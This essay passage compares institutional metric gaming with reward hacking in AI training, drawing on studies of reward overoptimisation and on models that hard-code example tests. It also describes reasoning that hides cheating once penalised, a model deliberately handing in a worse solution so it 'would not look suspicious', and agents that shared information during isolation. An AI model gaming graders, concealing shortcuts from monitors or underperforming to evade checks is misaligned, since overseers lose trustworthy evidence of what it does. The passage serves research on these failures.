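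Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 1,000 prompts and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in the gold score followed the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. This rule accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

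So beyond a certain divergence, more optimisation brings no further real gain unless the developer also collects more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm of their number, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41 percent. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow only as fast as that logarithm. This rule gives a rough idea of where proxy collapse will come, although the gold model is only a stand-in for people.

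Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found abrupt changes instead. They trained systems of different capability on flawed rewards. In one simulation, a network controlled some of the cars near a motorway slip road. The goal was short journeys, but the network was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Smaller networks let the cars merge. Larger ones held cars back on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast but left those cars stationary. Average speed rose, while performance on the real goal dropped sharply.

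The two results are compatible if the loopholes differ. A reward model has many small flaws, such as giving higher scores to long answers, and a model can exploit them a little at a time, so these loopholes are divisible in the earlier sense. Blocking a slip road, by contrast, raises the score only once a network can do it properly. Gao and colleagues also increased the amount of optimisation, while Pan and colleagues compared systems of different capability.

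Later work makes the jumps with capability look somewhat less mysterious. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast when gaming would take hold in a 4-billion-parameter model. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but the smaller model could already use both loopholes in the study. A loophole that only the larger model could use would not have appeared in the smaller model's runs.

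### What happens during a training run

Deng and colleagues built two loopholes into their programming problems. In one, they told the model that a function with a certain name would test its solution, but didn't show it the function. The model could write its own function with that name, and the grader would run it. In the other, the model could see a few example tests and write code that passed only those. When asked to count the ways of colouring a grid, the model wrote code that returned the correct numbers for three example grids and zero for every other grid. This closely resembles coaching pupils on the questions they expect in an exam.

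In both settings, an answer that used the loophole earned the same full reward as a correct one. Deng and colleagues date the start of the problem to the first step at which at least half of the answers use the loophole. They describe runs in which cheating was rare at first, then grew rapidly once the model had found the loophole. The grader, the reward and the loophole stayed the same, so this looks much more like a sudden outbreak than a steady response to pressure. However, the dated start depends on the threshold. In the worked example with a one-in-a-million loophole, 2 percent of answers use it at β = 9.9 and half do at β = 13.8.

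The starting rate of cheating was a poor predictor of when cheating would take over. Some models that cheated more before training took longer to reach the halfway point. In the formula above, a higher p always means an earlier takeover, so the formula leaves out something that affects real training. Part of what is missing is probably competition from honest answers, which varies with the problems and their order.

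Cheating began earlier when the model generated more answers per prompt. GRPO can strengthen a trick only if it appears in the group of answers to a prompt, and larger groups are more likely to include one. If the model cheats in 1 percent of answers, a group of 16 contains at least one cheat about 15 percent of the time, and a group of 64 about 47 percent of the time.

Chance also affected the starting date. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times, then used five of the runs to predict the median starting date in the other five. The average error was 23.5 percent, even though the recipe was the same. Their simulator had an error of 11.3 percent without using any runs of the recipe it was predicting.

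Whether cheating emerges also depends on the model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to several models, and only some began to cheat during training. A single run, with or without cheating, is therefore weak evidence about what the next model will do.

Reflection AI used three recipes while training one model to hold better conversations. It checked the reward model with a separate automated judge, which it regularly adjusted to match fresh human ratings. Under the first recipe, the judge's score peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited the reward model. Under the second, the score levelled off early. Under the third, which had a stronger reward model and fixes for the exploits, it rose throughout. Human ratings gave good evidence that this last rise was real. The judge predicted that people would prefer the final model to a rival 56.5 percent of the time,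 and human raters preferred it 56.3 percent of the time.

Work by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI shows a slower change. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on what it believes the grader wants. They further trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leaders valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then put both copies in a situation where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise.

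They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

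Two stages can't show whether the change was gradual. Across 14 programming tests measured at more stages, the model's tendency to side with the grader trended upwards, though more strongly in some tests than in others. An average over 14 tests can hide jumps in individual tests, as the averages for schools did. The experiment also measures a disposition that would make gaming more likely, not gaming itself.

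The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

### When training reaches the check

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to check whether a model is cheating, which makes it a kind of audit measure. It works only as long as few consequences depend on what the reasoning says.

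Google ran into this problem by accident when, in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa (2026) in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The run was small, and Google released no model from it. During training, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

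Suppose a batch of answers contained 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silent. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26 percent, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those visible to a reader of the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80. This simplifies by treating "signs of cheating" as a count of shortcuts, but it shows how a developer who relied on reading the reasoning could think cheating had fallen when it had risen.

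In a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely reason it stopped mentioning cheating in the other run. Google's figures cover only the start and end of that run, so they don't show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

### Does gaming grow in proportion to pressure?

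In the proportional model, managers always do some honest work, because each further lie is harder than the last. A grader that can't detect a loophole usually scores its thousandth use as highly as its first. Only the penalty for drift then limits how often the AI model uses it, so the loophole in the formula can take over almost all answers instead of a fixed quarter.

In that formula, gaming still rises smoothly with pressure, but it stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. The climb is gentler when the loophole has a smaller advantage. If the loophole earned only 0.1 points more than an honest answer, the rise from 10 to 90 percent would take 44 units of β instead of 4.4. So the view that gaming grows gradually with pressure may be about right for exploits that raise the score a little, such as longer answers, and misleading for those that raise it a lot.

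### Discovery and copying inside one model

Soviet managers learned tricks from each other, and the herding model explains why many might start using them at once. In an AI system, a trick can spread without one system copying another, because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt. A training update that makes the trick more likely on one prompt can also make it more likely on others.

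Deng and colleagues estimated how strongly cheating on each problem encouraged cheating on others. The most influential problems were those where the model had written code specifically for the example tests or taken some other crude shortcut. These deliberate-looking shortcuts eventually dominated, although at first they were fairly rare and much less common than honest but incorrect attempts that happened to pass the example tests. Focusing on the most frequent kind of bad answer at that stage would therefore have missed the kind that later took over.

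Cheating can spread well beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to cheat in training also cheated on harder programming problems, in 10 to 14 percent of the answers that passed the visible tests. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. When its beliefs about the grader changed, its behaviour shifted towards what the grader favoured by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

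A model can carry a useful habit into situations where it doesn't help. Reflection AI trained its model on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated customer for missing details. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. These questions became less common after the company added penalties for them.

A habit can also spread without raising the score itself, if it tends to occur in answers that score well for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that uses a trait's association with success to calculate how much it will spread. In a simple simulated model, the equation's predictions matched the actual changes very closely. A Soviet parallel would be a habit that spread because successful managers happened to have it, whether or not it helped them.

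AI systems can also copy one another. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had shared information during a test. This is closer to what happened among Soviet farms than anything inside a single training run. When many agents are running, one agent's discovery may reach others within the same day, without any update to the model.

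### When honest gains run out

Police commanders may turn to gaming when they run out of honest ways to reduce crime. In AI training, gaming depends on how often honest attempts succeed, because the training software compares answers with each other.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and cheating always earns 1. On average, cheating then earns 0.1 points more than an honest attempt if honest attempts succeed 90 percent of the time, and 0.9 points more if they succeed 10 percent of the time. If we treat honest attempts as a single behaviour, a cheat that starts at one in a million answers would reach half of all answers at β = 138 in the first case and at about β = 15 in the second.

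So a model that solves nearly every problem honestly has little left to gain from cheating, unless the developer brings in harder problems. Police commanders still had a reason to game their figures after succeeding, because one who had cut crime by half had to cut it further the next year.

Deng and colleagues' findings on the order of training problems fit this. The common practice of training on easy problems before hard ones brought on cheating earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that correct answers became rare once the hard problems began, which left few correct answers to reinforce instead of cheating. They then used their simulator to choose four orders that should delay cheating. In real training runs, cheating became dominant 96.6 percent later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. The models also produced slightly more correct solutions before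 that point.

This is some of the best evidence for the view that gaming comes late, because the researchers could rearrange the opportunities to score honestly without changing the loophole. It is less clear that the same effect explains Gao and colleagues' curves. Real gains in those curves also slowed before the decline, but the proxy became less accurate at the same time, because harder optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

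### Checks that go out of date

Washington's police department closed the unit that checked its crime reports. An automated grader scores every answer, so it doesn't stop working in that way. But one that was accurate at the start may become inaccurate as the model changes.

Reflection AI saw this in the human ratings it collected every two weeks on answers from its latest model. Early on, raters' overall preferences depended most on whether an answer covered everything. Once the model's answers had improved, those preferences depended more on whether an answer stayed on point. A grader built to match the early ratings would have kept rewarding coverage. The reward model also gave longer answers higher scores, so the company had to subtract a penalty for length.

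Another grader judged how confident the model was from its wording. Its five grades gave more credit for a confident correct answer than for a hesitant one, and less for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The model began to exploit the grader's reliance on wording. The company replaced the five grades with three, for correct answers, wrong answers and admissions that the model didn't know.

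No one had relaxed the checks in these cases. A school can have the same problem when a test stays the same for years, but teachers usually take some time to learn what it leaves out. In training, the model's answers may change enough within weeks to make a grader unreliable.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Explanations of human gaming rely heavily on fear and shame as restraints. Many teachers who would add a point to an essay's score would not erase a student's answer, and Volkswagen's engineers argued for months before they went ahead with cheating on emissions tests. A model has no career to lose, and reinforcement learning doesn't have to overcome any reluctance. If the grader doesn't penalise a trick, nothing in the reward discourages it the way the risk of dismissal discourages a person from cheating.

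Models can still hide what they do. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and handed in a deliberately worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Whatever the cause of such behaviour, it affects the evidence in the same way as a manager reporting 100.9 percent of the plan instead of 130.

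An AI model is also a single system, whereas a school district has thousands of people with different scruples and temptations. In the fixed-cost model of misreporting, a district's average could rise smoothly because each teacher had a different threshold for cheating. An AI model may start cheating on different prompts at different times, which could also smooth the rise. But a single update can affect its behavior on all prompts together, so cheating should spread faster than it would among separate people.

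The most important difference for research is that developers can measure the pressure and reverse it. They know the number of training steps and the penalty for drift, and they can go back to a version from before the problem began. Doing so also removes what the model has learned since, whereas a school authority that lowers the stakes can't make its teachers forget how the test works.

Developers can also test explanations directly, whereas nobody has comparable tests for Soviet farms. Reflection AI fitted one constant in its equations on a single run, then predicted how much different parts of the reward would rise in 318 others. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The related equation for behaviour also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink when the company changed the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*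 (2026) introduces a framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common.

### The case for forecasting from institutions

Some lessons from institutions carry over to AI systems because they don't depend on human motives. An average can hide sudden jumps whether people or AI systems produce them, and an audit measure becomes less reliable once rewards or penalties depend on it. Google's experience with written reasoning was what one would expect from studying police forces that audit their own figures.

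AI companies are also institutions, and their staff have careers and deadlines, so evidence about managers applies to them directly. Reflection AI, for example, used an average of benchmark results, an ordinary proxy, as a target when it chose between versions of its model. Its report contains no sign that anyone there gamed the average.

Institutions are a poor guide to when a model will start gaming its score. A developer can't use the years that passed before the Riazan scandal to predict how many training steps will pass before a model starts rewriting its tests, because that number depends on the model, the loophole and the order of the problems. The institutional evidence is also much weaker than the AI evidence, since two Soviet provinces provide far fewer cases than 325 repeated runs. Even the general shape of the failure over time may not carry over, because copying among people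 depends on contact and trust.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that any evidence would let developers forecast the breaking point, because, they argue, developers never know exactly how the score differs from what people want. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle.

The results of Deng and colleagues show that this does not hold in every case. They forecast when a model would start to cheat accurately enough to choose better training plans. But they had planted the loopholes themselves, could detect their use, and had earlier runs on the same problems in which models had cheated. The claim by Maier and colleagues is more plausible for loopholes that nobody has seen.

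Reading more answers before training is of limited help with rare loopholes. If a developer reads 300 answers from the starting model and none uses a particular loophole, the loophole's rate is very probably below 1 percent. A loophole that starts at 1 percent would make up half of all answers at β = 4.6, and one that starts at one in a million would do so at β = 13.8. The 300 answers are consistent with either starting rate.
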